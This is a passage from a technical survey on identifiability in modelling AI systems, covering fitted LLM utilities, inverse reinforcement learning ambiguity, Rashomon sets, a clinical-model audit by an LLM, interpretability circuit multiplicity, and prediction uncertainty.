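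Chawla and colleagues say the Thurstone model must satisfy this condition, but that is true only if the random part of every utility has the same distribution. Mazeika and colleagues let the distribution vary between outcomes. If A, B and C have means of 2, 1 and 0 and standard deviations of 3, 0.5 and 0.5, then A beats B 63% of the time and B beats C 92% of the time, but A beats C only 74% of the time. Failing the test therefore doesn't by itself rule out the surrogate in *Utility Engineering*. Cycles are stronger evidence against it, because no version of the Thurstone model can produce them except through sampling noise. GPT-OSS 20B's choices in the moral dilemmas formed a cycle. It sacrificed a male athlete rather than a male executive, the executive rather than an old woman, and the old woman rather than the athlete.

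Chawla and colleagues propose that an LLM has several consistent orderings and uses one of them, chosen at random, for each answer. A surrogate with up to five orderings often predicted held-out pairs better than a single Bradley-Terry model. For the moral dilemmas, the effective number of orderings ranged from 1.00 for Gemma 4 31B to 4.89 for DeepSeek-R1 14B. The highest estimates are doubtful because they are close to the limit of five, and the fitting procedure performed worse in recovery tests with five orderings. Multiple orderings also do not necessarily reflect multiple sets of values, since questions of fact produced them too. For example, DeepSeek-R1 14B ranked Denver third by population in two of its orderings and 41st in its main one.

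### From choices to other behaviour

A utility function that predicts an AI system's choices may fail to predict its other behaviour. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) fitted Thurstone utilities to seven LLMs and reached an average held-out accuracy of 94.4%. They then asked the LLMs to write essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations for a competition, and told them that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the text won. A panel of LLM judges compared texts written for high-utility outcomes with those written for low-utility ones, without seeing the promised outcome.

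The texts for high-utility outcomes won 51.2% of the comparisons, excluding ties (95% interval 48.7% to 53.6%). Two further experiments make it unlikely that the method was too insensitive to detect a difference. Urging an LLM to make an effort gave its text a win rate of 76.8%, and promising to fund something widely considered harmful reduced the win rate to 40.5% against a prompt with no promised outcome. The LLMs could therefore vary the quality of their writing, and what the sponsor promised to fund could affect that quality, but their fitted utilities did not predict how.

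Mazeika and colleagues report better results for open-ended questions, such as which painting to save from a fire. The largest LLMs named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time. But answering these questions still means choosing between outcomes, which is much closer to the fitting data than an essay competition is.

### Rewards inferred from actions

Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward function from the actions of an agent that makes a series of decisions. In state s the agent takes an action a, moves to state s′ and receives a reward R(s, a, s′). Its policy is its rule for choosing actions. The usual assumption is that the agent maximises the discounted total

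R₀ + γR₁ + γ²R₂ + …,

where Rₜ is the reward at step t and the discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, reduces the weight of later rewards.

Many reward functions can explain the same policy. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) notes that a reward of zero everywhere is always a solution, since every policy is then equally good. The same is true of any other constant reward. Multiplying all the rewards by a positive number also leaves the best policy unchanged.

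Potential-based shaping is a less obvious ambiguity. It takes any function h that gives a number to each state, called a potential, and changes the reward to

R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γh(s′) − h(s).

The amount added when the agent enters a state cancels the amount subtracted when it leaves. Over a long run, only the potential of the starting state remains, so every policy's total reward changes by the same amount.

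Suppose an agent looks after a server that is either working or down. Intervening restarts the server if it is down and breaks it if it is working, while waiting leaves it as it is. The first reward function gives a reward of 1 each time the agent waits while the server is working. A potential of 10 for a working server and 0 for one that is down, with γ = 0.9, gives the second reward function.

| State and action | First reward | Second reward |
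|---|---|---|
| Down, waits | 0 | 0 |
| Down, intervenes | 0 | 9 |
| Working, waits | 1 | 0 |
| Working, intervenes | 0 | −10 |

Under both rewards, the best policy is to restart the server when it is down and otherwise leave it alone. But the first reward suggests that the agent values having a working server, and the second that it values repairing it. Even if the agent sometimes made mistakes, we could not tell from its choices which reward it had. Under either reward, the better action's long-run value exceeds the worse one's by 0.9 when the server is down and by 1.9 when it is working, so the softmax rule gives the same choice probabilities.

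*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) works out which reward functions several kinds of data cannot distinguish, even in unlimited amounts. It then compares this ambiguity with the intended use of the reward, because some uses give the same result for every reward that fits the data. The kind of data also matters. Asking whether the agent prefers the single step of leaving a working server alone or that of repairing one that is down would distinguish the two rewards, since the first assigns 1 to waiting and 0 to repair, while the second assigns 0 to waiting and 9 to repair.

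### When the environment changes

Two rewards with the same best policy in one environment can have different best policies in another. Suppose the server now restarts itself if the agent waits, but an intervention keeps it down. Under the first reward, the agent should wait. If a researcher has recorded the second reward by state and action, as in the table, it gives 9 for every intervention while the server is down, whether or not the repair works. Intervening for ever is then worth 9/(1 − 0.9) = 90. The agent should even break a working server, because that loses 10 but leads to interventions worth 0.9 × 90 = 81.

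If the 9 is instead a reward for the server coming back up, waiting is optimal under both reward functions. The original data are consistent with both versions, because every intervention on a server that was down succeeded. Potential-based shaping is harmless in a new environment only if the shaped reward depends on the state the agent actually reaches.

Observing the agent in more than one environment can reduce the ambiguity. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, study agents that maximise reward plus a bonus for varying their actions, and so follow a softmax rule. If such an agent acts on the same reward under two different discount factors, or in sufficiently different environments, its policies determine the reward up to a constant.

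In the original server problem with γ = 0.5, the same actions are still optimal under both rewards in the table. But when the server is down, intervening is now better than waiting by 0.5 under the first reward and by 4.5 under the second. A softmax agent with a sensitivity of 1 would intervene 62% of the time under the first and 99% under the second. An agent that always took the best action would behave identically under both, so only the frequency of mistakes distinguishes the two rewards.

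*Utilizing Prior Solutions for Reward Shaping and Composition in Entropy-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes when two environments are too similar for the reward to be recovered. The reward remains ambiguous if one potential in the first environment and another in the second lead to the same shaped reward. A constant added to every reward can therefore never be recovered. For example, adding 1 to every reward is equivalent to a potential of −10 in every state when γ = 0.9, and −2 in every state when γ = 0.5.

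These results are hard to apply to LLMs. A researcher can change an LLM agent's tools or instructions, but usually cannot set its discount factor. *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) considers two agents with different discount rates and transitions, but it also requires them to share one reward function. A neutral midpoint was enough to remove GPT-4o's ranking of countries, so researchers should not assume that an LLM acts on the same reward in two different settings.

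### Separating goals from competence

Methods like these assume that the agent pursues its goals reasonably well. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, ask what researchers can learn without that assumption. They model an agent as a reward function and a planner, which turns the reward into a policy and includes all the agent's biases and mistakes. Behaviour reveals only the policy, and for any policy and any reward, some planner produces that policy from that reward.

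For example, a chatbot that refuses dangerous requests might have a reward for preventing harm and a planner that pursues it competently. It might instead have a reward for causing harm and a planner that always picks the worst action for that reward. Or its reward might be zero, with a planner that refuses dangerous requests whatever the reward. All three descriptions predict the same behaviour on every prompt, so testing the chatbot in more environments cannot distinguish between them.

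The natural response is to prefer the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and reward, and argue in four steps that this does not help:

1. Applying a planner to its reward gives the policy, so a program for any planner and reward becomes a program for the policy with little extra code. No explanation can therefore be much simpler than the policy itself.
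2. A few lines of code can turn the policy into a trivial explanation, such as the planner that ignores its reward. Such explanations are therefore among the simplest available.
3. Reversing both the planner and the reward also takes little code, so the reward for causing harm is about as simple as the reward for preventing it.
4. An explanation that people would find reasonable is probably more complex than the trivial ones, because it has to specify how far each action departs from the agent's goals.

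The first three steps hold for any programming language that can express these operations briefly. The fourth is a conjecture supported by evidence about human psychology, such as the way irrelevant numbers affect what people will pay. This evidence may not apply to AI. A small agent trained by a known method could have a planner that is simple to describe, and a simplicity rule might then work better. Even then, the rule could not distinguish an explanation from its reversal.

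Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that researchers need normative assumptions about what counts as a sensible goal or an approximately rational action, and that observation cannot supply them. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* accepts that the general problem is unsolvable, but points out that the reward is identifiable if the agent is fully rational and someone can design a series of tasks for it. Some weaker assumptions about rationality are also enough. This reply is more convincing for some agents than for others. Armstrong and Mindermann object that human mistakes are systematic, so even the common assumption of rational choice with random errors is too strong. The fixed answers of A suggest that the same is true of LLMs.

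Another reply is that AI researchers can look beyond behaviour. Mazeika and colleagues trained linear probes, which are simple formulas applied to an LLM's internal activations, to predict the fitted utilities. In the largest LLM they tested, the probes explained its preferences almost as well as the utilities themselves did. This is some evidence against a planner that ignores its reward, but it does not rule out the reversed explanation, because changing the sign of a linear formula that predicts a utility makes it predict the negative of that utility.

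The chatbot's reward matters for predicting its behaviour once its planner changes. If further training made the chatbot better at achieving its goals, a reward for preventing harm would lead to more reliable refusals, while a reward for causing harm would lead to help with dangerous requests.

### Rewards inferred from trained language models

*Insights from the Inverse* (2024) applied inverse reinforcement learning to language models with 70 million and 410 million parameters, and compared the inferred rewards with the known reward for avoiding toxic text. The best inferred rewards separated toxic from non-toxic sentences much as the known reward did, but some of the others separated them poorly.

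In one poor result for the smaller model, toxic sentences received an average reward of 406.15 and non-toxic ones 407.34, with standard deviations of about 1. *Insights from the Inverse* describes this as no clear distinction, but the gap between the averages is larger than either standard deviation. The high averages themselves are meaningless, because adding a constant to every reward makes no difference. If the rewards were normally distributed, a randomly chosen non-toxic sentence would score higher than a randomly chosen toxic one about 80% of the time. This reward function is worse than the best ones, but it still partly separates toxic from non-toxic sentences.

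*Insights from the Inverse* describes the variety of inferred rewards as useful because each could reflect a different human preference. The variety does show how uncertain the inference is, but when two inferred rewards rank the same sentences differently, at most one can match the reward used in training.

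## What if models of different form fit the behaviour equally well?

Even if a surrogate's parameters are identifiable, a surrogate with a different formula may reproduce the same behaviour about as well. Models of different form rarely make exactly the same predictions, as parameter settings linked by a symmetry do, so researchers compare them using a tolerance. Semenova, Rudin and Parr (2019), in *A Study in Rashomon Curves and Volumes*, define the Rashomon set as

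{f in F : L(f) ≤ L(f*) + ε},

where F is the class of models under consideration, L(f) is the error of model f on the data, f* is the model in the class with the smallest error, and ε is the tolerance. The class can mix forms, such as linear formulas, polynomials and decision trees. For a behavioural surrogate, the error is the mismatch with the target system's recorded outputs. The name comes from Akira Kurosawa's film *Rashomon*, in which four characters give very different accounts of the same crimes. The statistician Leo Breiman borrowed it in 2001 for problems that many different models solve about equally well.

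### How much do equally good models disagree?

Suppose the chatbot's operator labels each prompt in a log of 100 as dangerous or harmless and as hostile or polite, then compares four simple rules for predicting refusals. The chatbot refused all 40 prompts that were dangerous and hostile, and answered all 40 that were harmless and polite. It refused six of the ten dangerous but polite prompts and four of the ten harmless but hostile ones. All four rules predict the 80 clear cases correctly, so they differ only on the other 20.

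| The surrogate refuses if the prompt is | Errors on dangerous, polite prompts | Errors on harmless, hostile prompts | Total errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| dangerous | 4 | 4 | 8 |
| both dangerous and hostile | 6 | 4 | 10 |
| dangerous or hostile (or both) | 4 | 6 | 10 |
| hostile | 6 | 6 | 12 |

With a tolerance of two errors per 100 prompts, the Rashomon set contains every rule in the table except the one based on hostility alone.

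*Predictive Multiplicity in Classification* (Marx, Calmon and Ustun, 2019) measures disagreement in two ways. Ambiguity is the share of inputs on which at least one model in the set contradicts the best model. Here it is 20%, because the "both" rule contradicts the danger rule on the ten dangerous but polite prompts, and the "or" rule contradicts it on the ten harmless but hostile ones. Discrepancy is the largest share of inputs on which any single model contradicts the best one, here 10%. The Rashomon ratio, introduced by Semenova and colleagues, is the share of the whole class of models that belongs to the set. There are 16 possible rules, because a rule can refuse or answer each of the four kinds of prompt, and three are in the set, so the ratio is 3/16, or 19%.

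Disagreement can be much greater in real data. Marx and colleagues studied predictions of criminal reoffending and found a linear classifier that was only 1% less accurate than the best one but contradicted it for over 17% of people. For 44% of people, the prediction depended on which classifier within that 1% margin was used.

They also prove that the discrepancy cannot exceed 2L(f*) + ε when the error is the share of wrong predictions. Wherever two yes-or-no models disagree, one of them must be wrong, so they cannot disagree more often than the sum of their error rates. Raising the tolerance in the example to four errors admits the hostility rule. It makes 12 errors and the danger rule makes eight, and the two disagree on 20 prompts, the most the bound allows.

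The bound implies that two surrogates that each match 99% of the target's recorded outputs can contradict each other on at most 2% of the record. But it doesn't apply to other inputs, and it doesn't limit disagreement about explanations. Marx and colleagues give an example of two classifiers that make identical predictions on all the training data but attach different importance to the two input variables. *Predictive Multiplicity in Probabilistic Classification* (2022) adapts both measures to models that output probabilities by counting only changes of at least a chosen size.

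A large Rashomon set can be an advantage because it may contain a model that people can understand. *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma* (2025) argues that noise in the world produces large Rashomon sets, which give rise to models that are both simple and accurate. *A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise* (2023) found that the Rashomon ratio fell on 19 datasets as decision trees and linear models became more complex. This argument concerns the prediction of noisy outcomes, so it applies less clearly to a surrogate for a clinical model that always returns the same risk for the same patient, where fitting the model more closely does not mean fitting noise. An LLM whose answers vary from run to run is closer to the noisy case.

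### Surrogates for clinical models

The audit by Liu and Yang, in which GPT-6 Astra wrote surrogates for 32 clinical models, is a useful test because they knew what was wrong with the models. They first trained eight models on about 11,700 patients from a large stroke trial. Four predicted death within six months, and four predicted death or dependency. Each group of four consisted of a logistic regression, gradient-boosted trees, a neural network, and an explainable boosting machine, which adds up a fitted curve for each input and a few interactions. All eight had C statistics between 0.789 and 0.794. (The C statistic is the probability that a model assigns a higher risk to a patient who had the outcome than to one who did not.) The four models for each outcome are therefore part of a Rashomon set themselves.

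Liu and Yang then made three flawed copies of each model. One understated the risk for a subgroup of patients, another reversed the effect of a known risk factor, and a third changed the risk abruptly at an arbitrary value of age, blood pressure or time since the stroke. GPT-6 Astra audited all 32 models three times each. It could send a model data on invented patients and receive the predicted log-odds. Liu and Yang prompted it to look for problems of these three kinds but didn't mention that they had planted any. They used a program to judge the replies by rules they had fixed before the first run.

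High scores, such as GPT-6 Astra's mean R² of 0.976 (with a median of 128 terms) and the analyst's 0.959 (with 42), show that two surrogates behave similarly. If two surrogates of one model had exactly these scores, their root-mean-square errors would be √0.024 = 0.155 and √0.041 = 0.202 standard deviations of the model's output, so the root-mean-square difference between them on the same patients would be at most 0.357 standard deviations. Both would therefore approximate the same function on patients like those in the test.

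The scores are much weaker evidence about how the model computes its predictions. The analyst's formula had nearly the same structure as the original logistic regressions, including the same two interactions. But GPT-6 Astra's surrogates had a higher mean R² across the logistic regressions and their flawed copies (0.995 against 0.988), probably because the analyst's formula could not fully represent the planted flaws. So a surrogate can be closer to a model in structure and still have lower fidelity.

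R² also averages over patients, so it can be high despite a serious local error. Suppose a model's log-odds have a variance of 1.5, and a flaw lowers them by 1 for 6% of patients, the smallest share among the planted subgroups. If a surrogate missed this flaw but was otherwise perfect, its mean squared error would be 0.06 and its R² would be 1 − 0.06/1.5 = 0.96.

GPT-6 Astra found the planted flaw in 69 of 72 runs, but the three runs on each model always had the same outcome, so the result amounts to 23 successes out of 24. It missed only the weakest of the reversed effects. A script by Liu and Yang found all 24 flaws, but they had designed it for these three kinds of flaw and given it a list of known risk factors.

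GPT-6 Astra listed many other problems. Liu and Yang could check 1,089 of the reports against the audited models. They had decided in advance to require an average effect of at least 0.25 in log-odds, and 60% of these reports failed. They sorted the failures into three groups after seeing the results.

| Result of the check | Reports | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Passed | 434 | 40% |
| Present on average, but smaller than 0.25 | 412 | 38% |
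| Present only for some patients | 79 | 7% |
| Not found in the model | 164 | 15% |

Most of the failed reports therefore described real but small effects, usually steps. The reports also depended on the form of the audited model. GPT-6 Astra listed around 20 problems per run for the boosted trees and boosting machines, which produce steps by construction, but only 1.5 for the logistic regressions. Because the original models predicted patients' outcomes about equally well, a small step probably reflects the model's form rather than a fact about strokes. A direct test checked whether the 601 unexpected relationships that GPT-6 Astra found in the unflawed models held for patients who joined the trial later. Only 11% did, compared with 6% for randomly chosen pairs of inputs.

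### When several models agree

A researcher could fit several models and trust only the conclusions they share. Wang, Ragodos and colleagues (2024), in *From Model Explanation to Data Misinterpretation*, tested this idea on simulated data with known relationships. They used two popular explanation methods: SHAP, which divides a prediction among the inputs, and LIME, which fits a small linear surrogate to a model's behaviour near one input. When equally accurate models had similar explanations, those explanations were more likely to match the true relationships. Agreement between the models' predictions was a weaker sign that the explanations were correct.

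However, the explanation method can make models appear to agree. Spieker, Betten and Gotlieb (2026), in *Metamorphic Testing with the Rashomon Set*, trained 85 models on each of two datasets and kept those with an error within 15% of the best, which left 16 models of house prices and 27 of wine quality. Pairs of wine models almost never had different top inputs under LIME, but they did in 12% of comparisons under SHAP. Spieker and colleagues cannot tell whether one input dominates or LIME's simple form conceals the differences. The 16 house-price models came from a single family of methods, so their agreement is weak evidence about models of other forms.

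Disagreement between two models' explanations can also be misleading. In 66% to 76% of the cases where SHAP ranked different inputs highest for two models, the models' measured sensitivities did not match that difference.

### One hypothesis, two surrogates

Some researchers start from a verbal hypothesis about how a system works and build a surrogate to test it. Braun and Kunz (2024) did this for GPT-3.5 in *A Hypothesis-Driven Framework for the Analysis of Self-Rationalising Models*. They gave GPT-3.5 pairs of sentences and asked it to decide whether the first implied the second, contradicted it or did neither, and to explain its answers. They hypothesised that GPT-3.5 compares parts of the two sentences, classifies each pair of parts, and combines the results using fixed rules.

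Braun and Kunz divided each sentence into subject, verb, object, location and clothing. One of their surrogates compared all 25 pairs of parts, and the other left out six that seemed irrelevant, such as the subject of one sentence and the object of the other. Both surrogates predicted a contradiction if any pair conflicted. They predicted an implication if each part of the second sentence followed from some part of the first, and "neutral" otherwise. The larger surrogate matched GPT-3.5's answer 46.8% of the time, and the smaller one 55.6%.

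Braun and Kunz conclude that their hypothesis has no unique surrogate, because its wording is compatible with many structures. This ambiguity makes the hypothesis hard to test, but it is a different problem from a large Rashomon set, since neither surrogate predicts GPT-3.5 well. The larger surrogate could imitate the smaller one by always classifying the six extra pairs as neutral, so its lower score comes from how it was fitted, not from a limit on what it can express. Braun and Kunz suspect that it learned from irrelevant connections. A better implementation might raise either score, so these low scores do not refute the hypothesis.

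### Does looking inside settle the matter?

If surrogates fit the behaviour equally well, a researcher with access to the target system can examine its internals, though this does not necessarily produce a better surrogate. When Liu and Yang gave GPT-6 Astra the weights of two neural networks as well as query access, its surrogates reached a mean R² of 0.951, compared with 0.947 from queries alone. But R² measures only how closely the outputs match, and the weights might still reveal how a network produces its outputs.

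Mechanistic interpretability explains a neural network by identifying an algorithm and the parts of the network that carry it out. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) tested whether the field's usual criteria lead to a single explanation. They trained tiny networks on Boolean functions such as XOR, which is true when exactly one of its two inputs is true. A network with two hidden layers of three neurons each is small enough for a computer to test every possible circuit, meaning a subset of neurons and connections that links the inputs to the output.

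They ran each circuit with the rest of the network removed. In one XOR network, 85 circuits reproduced the function perfectly. They then assigned a logic gate, such as AND or OR, to every neuron in each of these circuits and counted the assignments consistent with the neurons' activations. They found an average of 535.8 per circuit, or 45,543 in total.

Méloux and colleagues also worked in the opposite direction, starting from an algorithm and looking for neurons that act as its intermediate steps. In their test, the interchange intervention, a researcher runs the network on one input, records the activations of the chosen neurons, and inserts them while running the network on another input. The researcher then makes the same swap in the algorithm. The neurons pass if the network and the algorithm give the same output for every pair of inputs. Méloux and colleagues tried two algorithms on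 the XOR network, and both passed, with 159 ways of matching their steps to neurons.

Larger networks had more explanations. As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 in the search that began with circuits, and from 8 to 3,700 in the search that began with algorithms. Training a network on up to four functions at once reduced the number. Choosing the sparsest circuit still left more than one explanation. In the last few layers of a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, Méloux and colleagues found 3,209 valid circuits.

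These counts probably exaggerate the number of different algorithms. In another XOR network, four of 56 candidate formulas passed the interchange test. Two of them amount to "A or B, and not both" and "not (both or neither)", which are the same calculation written in two ways. The same neuron represents "not both" in one formula and "both" in the other. The ambiguity about where a step takes place was more substantial, because either of two neurons could represent "A or B", which resembles collinearity in a regression.

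Nobody can list all the circuits in a language model, so researchers rely on search methods with many adjustable settings. Mahale (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity*, measured the effect of those settings on GPT-2 small, an early language model. The model's task was to complete sentences such as "Anna and Tom went to the shop, and Tom gave a book to" with the right name. Mahale tried 15,840 combinations of settings taken from published implementations, and 7,561 of them produced a circuit. A program then described each circuit's size and the layers it mainly used in a short statement designed for the technical documentation that the EU's AI Act requires.

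Two randomly chosen combinations led to different statements 73.2% of the time. The most common statement, with a 41.1% share, described a large circuit mainly in the early layers. The next, with 28.5%, described a small circuit mainly in the late layers. The median pair of circuits shared only 4% of their combined connections.

Part of this instability comes from circuit size, which varied from 10 to 10,000 connections. When Mahale took circuits of equal size and compared only their layers, 27.1% of pairs still disagreed. Random circuits of the same sizes disagreed 38.2% of the time, so the search results are not purely random. The experiment covers one model and one task, and just over half of the circuits came from one of the four evaluation metrics, so the exact percentages may not apply elsewhere.

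### Does an explanation only need to work?

Méloux and colleagues consider the pragmatic reply that incompatible explanations are acceptable if each predicts the system's behaviour or helps people control it. Liu and Yang's results support this reply for auditing. An auditor looking for patients whose risk a model understates does not need to know whether 42 terms or 128 describe the model better. The auditor can query the model to check each suspected problem, and such checks exposed the 15% of reports that Liu and Yang could not find.

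The pragmatic reply also works for predicting the XOR network, since all 85 circuits give the correct output, but control is more difficult. Suppose a neuron belongs to one perfect circuit but not to a second. An engineer who knew only the first circuit might expect the network to stop computing XOR without that neuron. Yet if the engineer removed it along with everything else outside the second circuit, what remained would still compute XOR. The circuit test shows that a set of neurons is sufficient for the behaviour, but not that it is necessary. An explanation that predicts outputs perfectly can therefore be wrong about the effect of an intervention, so anyone who offers the pragmatic reply has to specify which interventions matter.

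Mahale's circuits are a harder case because they do not even make the same predictions. Their agreement on which sentences they got right was barely better than chance (Cohen's kappa of 0.015, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement), so they are not interchangeable. A pragmatist could reasonably reject many of them as poor explanations, since a third had only ten connections and accuracy ranged from about 51% to 95% across circuit sizes. But kappa stayed below 0.05 at every size, so the more accurate circuits also tended to fail on different sentences.

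Two circuits that predict equally well would still be a problem if a regulator asked how the system works and one auditor pointed to the early layers while another pointed to the late layers. The pragmatic reply can help only if the regulator asks something more specific, such as how the output changes when an engineer disables the late layers. The auditors could then test their answers on the model itself.

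## When do uncertain parameters still give reliable predictions?

Data can constrain a prediction even when most of the individual parameters are very uncertain, as long as the prediction depends only on combinations of parameters that the data have fixed. Transtrum and colleagues explain this in terms of stiff combinations, which the data constrain tightly, and sloppy ones, which the data barely constrain. If a prediction also depends on a sloppy combination, it may remain very uncertain even when the surrogate fits the record almost perfectly.

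### The variance of a prediction

A researcher can check how uncertain a prediction is before making any new observation. If y is the surrogate's prediction for a new input, its variance is approximately

Var(y) ≈ gᵀF⁻¹g.

Here g lists the derivative of the prediction with respect to each parameter. F is the Fisher information matrix of the fitting data, and its inverse approximates the variances and covariances of the parameter estimates. Multiplying this inverse by g on both sides gives the approximate variance in the prediction due to uncertainty about the parameters.

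The formula is easier to interpret when written with the eigenvectors v_k of F and their eigenvalues λ_k:

Var(y) ≈ Σ (g·v_k)² / λ_k.

Each term is the square of the prediction's sensitivity to one parameter direction, divided by the information the data contain about that direction. A small eigenvalue does not make the prediction unreliable if the prediction hardly changes along its eigenvector.

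If an eigenvalue is zero, F has no inverse, but the data still determine any prediction for which the corresponding g·v_k is also zero. For example, equivalent settings of El and colleagues' three couplings give the same forecasts on every network. The redundancy in Itkin's ring data is harmless only for agents with four neighbours, because the data do not constrain predictions for any others.

### A polite request for dangerous information

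For the refusal surrogate, the log-odds b0 + b1 x1 + b2 x2 are the simplest quantity to predict, because their derivatives with respect to b0, b1 and b2 are 1, x1 and x2. For the 1,000 logged prompts, the eigenvalue was 495 for raising both slopes together and 5 for raising one while lowering the other.

The prediction for a dangerous and hostile request, rated (1, 1), depends on the slopes only through their sum, which contributes a variance of 2/495 = 0.004 (standard deviation 0.06). The prediction for a dangerous but polite request, rated (1, −1), depends on the slopes only through their difference, which contributes a variance of 2/5 = 0.4 (standard deviation 0.63). Uncertainty about b0 adds 0.004 to both variances, raising the standard deviations to 0.09 and 0.64.

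Suppose the best fit is b0 = 0 and b1 = b2 = 0.2. The predicted chance of refusal is then 60% for the hostile request, with a 95% range of 56% to 64%. For the polite request it is 50%, with a range of 22% to 78%. The table shows the predictions of three parameter settings that fit the log about equally well. (The log-likelihoods of the first and last are only 1.25 below the maximum.)

| b1 | b2 | Dangerous and hostile (1, 1) | Dangerous but polite (1, −1) |
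|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | −0.3 | 60% | 73% |
| 0.2 | 0.2 | 60% | 50% |
| −0.3 | 0.7 | 60% | 27% |

On a typical logged prompt, the first and last settings differ by about five percentage points. On the polite request they differ by 46.

The polite request is unusual because its two ratings differ by 2, which is ten times the standard deviation of that gap in the log (0.2). Distance from the average prompt matters much less. If both ratings were 3, the request would be extreme, but the standard deviation of its log-odds would be only 0.20.

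Transtrum and colleagues argue that models with loosely determined parameters predict well when they interpolate between observed data. As the refusal example shows, a prediction from several inputs counts as interpolation only if the data contain similar combinations of those inputs.

### Ensembles of parameter settings

The variance formula approximates the log-likelihood as quadratic around the best fit and the prediction as linear in the parameters. In *Extracting falsifiable predictions from sloppy models*, Gutenkunst, Casey and colleagues (2007) compare the formula with a method that needs neither approximation. They use MCMC to draw an ensemble of parameter settings consistent with the data, calculate the prediction for each setting, and take the spread of the results as the uncertainty. Researchers can reuse the same ensemble for any number of predictions.

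In the 48-parameter growth-factor model, the formula greatly overstated the uncertainty in one protein's activity after stimulation, especially in the first few minutes. If an experiment had found three-quarters activity at eight minutes, the ensemble would have shown that some assumption in the model was probably wrong, but the formula's range was too wide to reveal the conflict.

Gutenkunst and colleagues warn that the formula can also understate uncertainty, which may be more damaging because researchers might then reject a model that is consistent with the data. As with parameter intervals, the errors arise mainly in sloppy directions, where the quadratic approximation is poor.

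The 95% range also depends on the scale used to calculate it. Suppose the refusal surrogate predicts a 90% chance of refusal, and the log-odds have a standard deviation of 0.64. Calculating the range in log-odds and converting it to probabilities gives 72% to 97%. Applying the formula directly to the probability gives 79% to 101%, which starts too high and includes impossible values.

Ensembles can be hard to compute because small steps move through the sloppy directions very slowly, while the sampler rejects most large steps for changing the stiff combinations too much. Gutenkunst and colleagues use the Fisher information matrix to adjust the step size in each direction, and recalculate it periodically because the narrow region of good fits is also curved.

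Another method, the prediction profile likelihood, fixes the prediction instead of a parameter at a series of values and finds the best fit compatible with each. *Likelihood based observability analysis and confidence intervals for predictions of dynamic models* applies this method even to models with non-identifiable parameters, and uses the term non-observability for cases where the data do not sufficiently determine a prediction. *Making Predictions Using Poorly Identified Mathematical Models* instead profiles parameters in pairs and carries the results through to the predictions, which also shows how particular parameters contribute to the uncertainty in the predictions.

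### Why the errors must be correlated

The original fit left every parameter of the growth-factor model very uncertain, but the ensemble gave a narrow prediction for the activity of the protein ERK when one branch of the signalling network was inactive. In their survey of biological models, Gutenkunst and colleagues calculated how precisely a researcher would have to measure each parameter separately to predict ERK activity equally well. The prediction involves 24 of the 48 parameters, and the researcher would need to know each of those 24 to within about 25%.

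They then supposed that 23 of the 24 parameters were known this precisely and that the last, a rate constant, could lie anywhere in a 1,000-fold range. The prediction became so uncertain that it would probably be useless, even though every parameter was now better known than after the original fit. About 18 of the 24 parameters had this effect if left unmeasured.

The fit gave better predictions because its errors were correlated. When one fitted parameter is too high, others are off in ways that compensate, whereas errors in separate measurements do not cancel. The slopes fitted to the refusal log, b1 and b2, also have correlated errors. If the operator published only their standard deviations, 0.32 each, a reader who assumed independent errors would calculate that the slopes contribute a standard deviation of 0.45 to both predictions. The correct values are 0.06 for the hostile request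 and 0.63 for the polite one. The operator should therefore publish the covariances or an ensemble as well as the separate intervals.

### A narrow interval can be wrong

All of these methods assume that the surrogate's formula is correct, so their intervals do not account for misspecification.

Suppose another operator labels each prompt as dangerous or harmless and as hostile or polite. The operator has 1,000 prompts of each combination except dangerous and polite, which never occurs. The chatbot refused 10% of the harmless polite prompts, 20% of the harmless hostile ones and 50% of the dangerous hostile ones. The operator fits the same logistic formula as before, with x1 = 1 for dangerous prompts and x2 = 1 for hostile ones.

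With three parameters and three kinds of prompt, the surrogate matches all three refusal rates exactly. For a dangerous but polite prompt, it predicts a 31% chance of refusal, with a 95% interval of 25% to 37%. But suppose that danger affects this chatbot only when the wording is hostile. The correct formula then contains an interaction,

log-odds of refusal = b0 + b1 x1 + b2 x2 + b12 x1 x2,

with b1 = 0 and b12 = 1.39. The chatbot would refuse only 10% of dangerous polite prompts, far below the interval. A hundred times as many prompts of the same three kinds would make matters worse, because the interval would shrink to between 30% and 31% and still be wrong.

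If the operator adds the missing interaction term, b12, to the surrogate, the data become compatible with any chance of refusal for a dangerous polite prompt. This is because every dangerous prompt in the log is also hostile, so adding any number to b1 and subtracting it from b12 leaves all the fitted rates unchanged. The earlier interval was narrow because the operator had assumed that b12 was zero, which can't be tested with this log.

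A bad fit sometimes does show that a model is misspecified. White and colleagues simulated cells with a more detailed, 70-parameter version of the growth-factor model. They then fitted the 48-parameter version to data from the five experiments that other researchers had designed to determine its parameters. If the smaller model had been adequate, the sum of squared errors, measured in units of the noise, would have been about 7,000. It was usually above 100,000 and never below 96,000.

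White and colleagues estimated that the model's own error was 3.7 times the measurement noise, and widened the intervals to allow for it. The parameters were still known to within about 40%, whereas some had been uncertain by a factor of a million in the original fit. But the predictions were now so uncertain that they covered almost the whole possible range. The same model had fitted the original data well and correctly predicted the results of new experiments. The predictions became worse even though the parameters were better determined, because the experiments used for the later fit depended on details that the model left out.

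A similar pattern appeared in real data on how intestinal cells survive radiation. When experiments chosen to improve the parameter estimates were added, the estimated model error rose from 0.76 to 2.0 times the noise.

### Flexible models and unseen strings

A neural network surrogate can represent almost any kind of interaction, so it is less likely to be misspecified, but the data may not constrain its predictions for inputs they do not contain. *Position* (Reizinger, Ujváry and colleagues, 2024) demonstrates this for language models, which assign a probability to each possible next token. If an opening never occurs in the training text, the probabilities a model assigns after it do not affect how well the model fits. Two models that differ only in how they continue such openings are therefore observationally equivalent.

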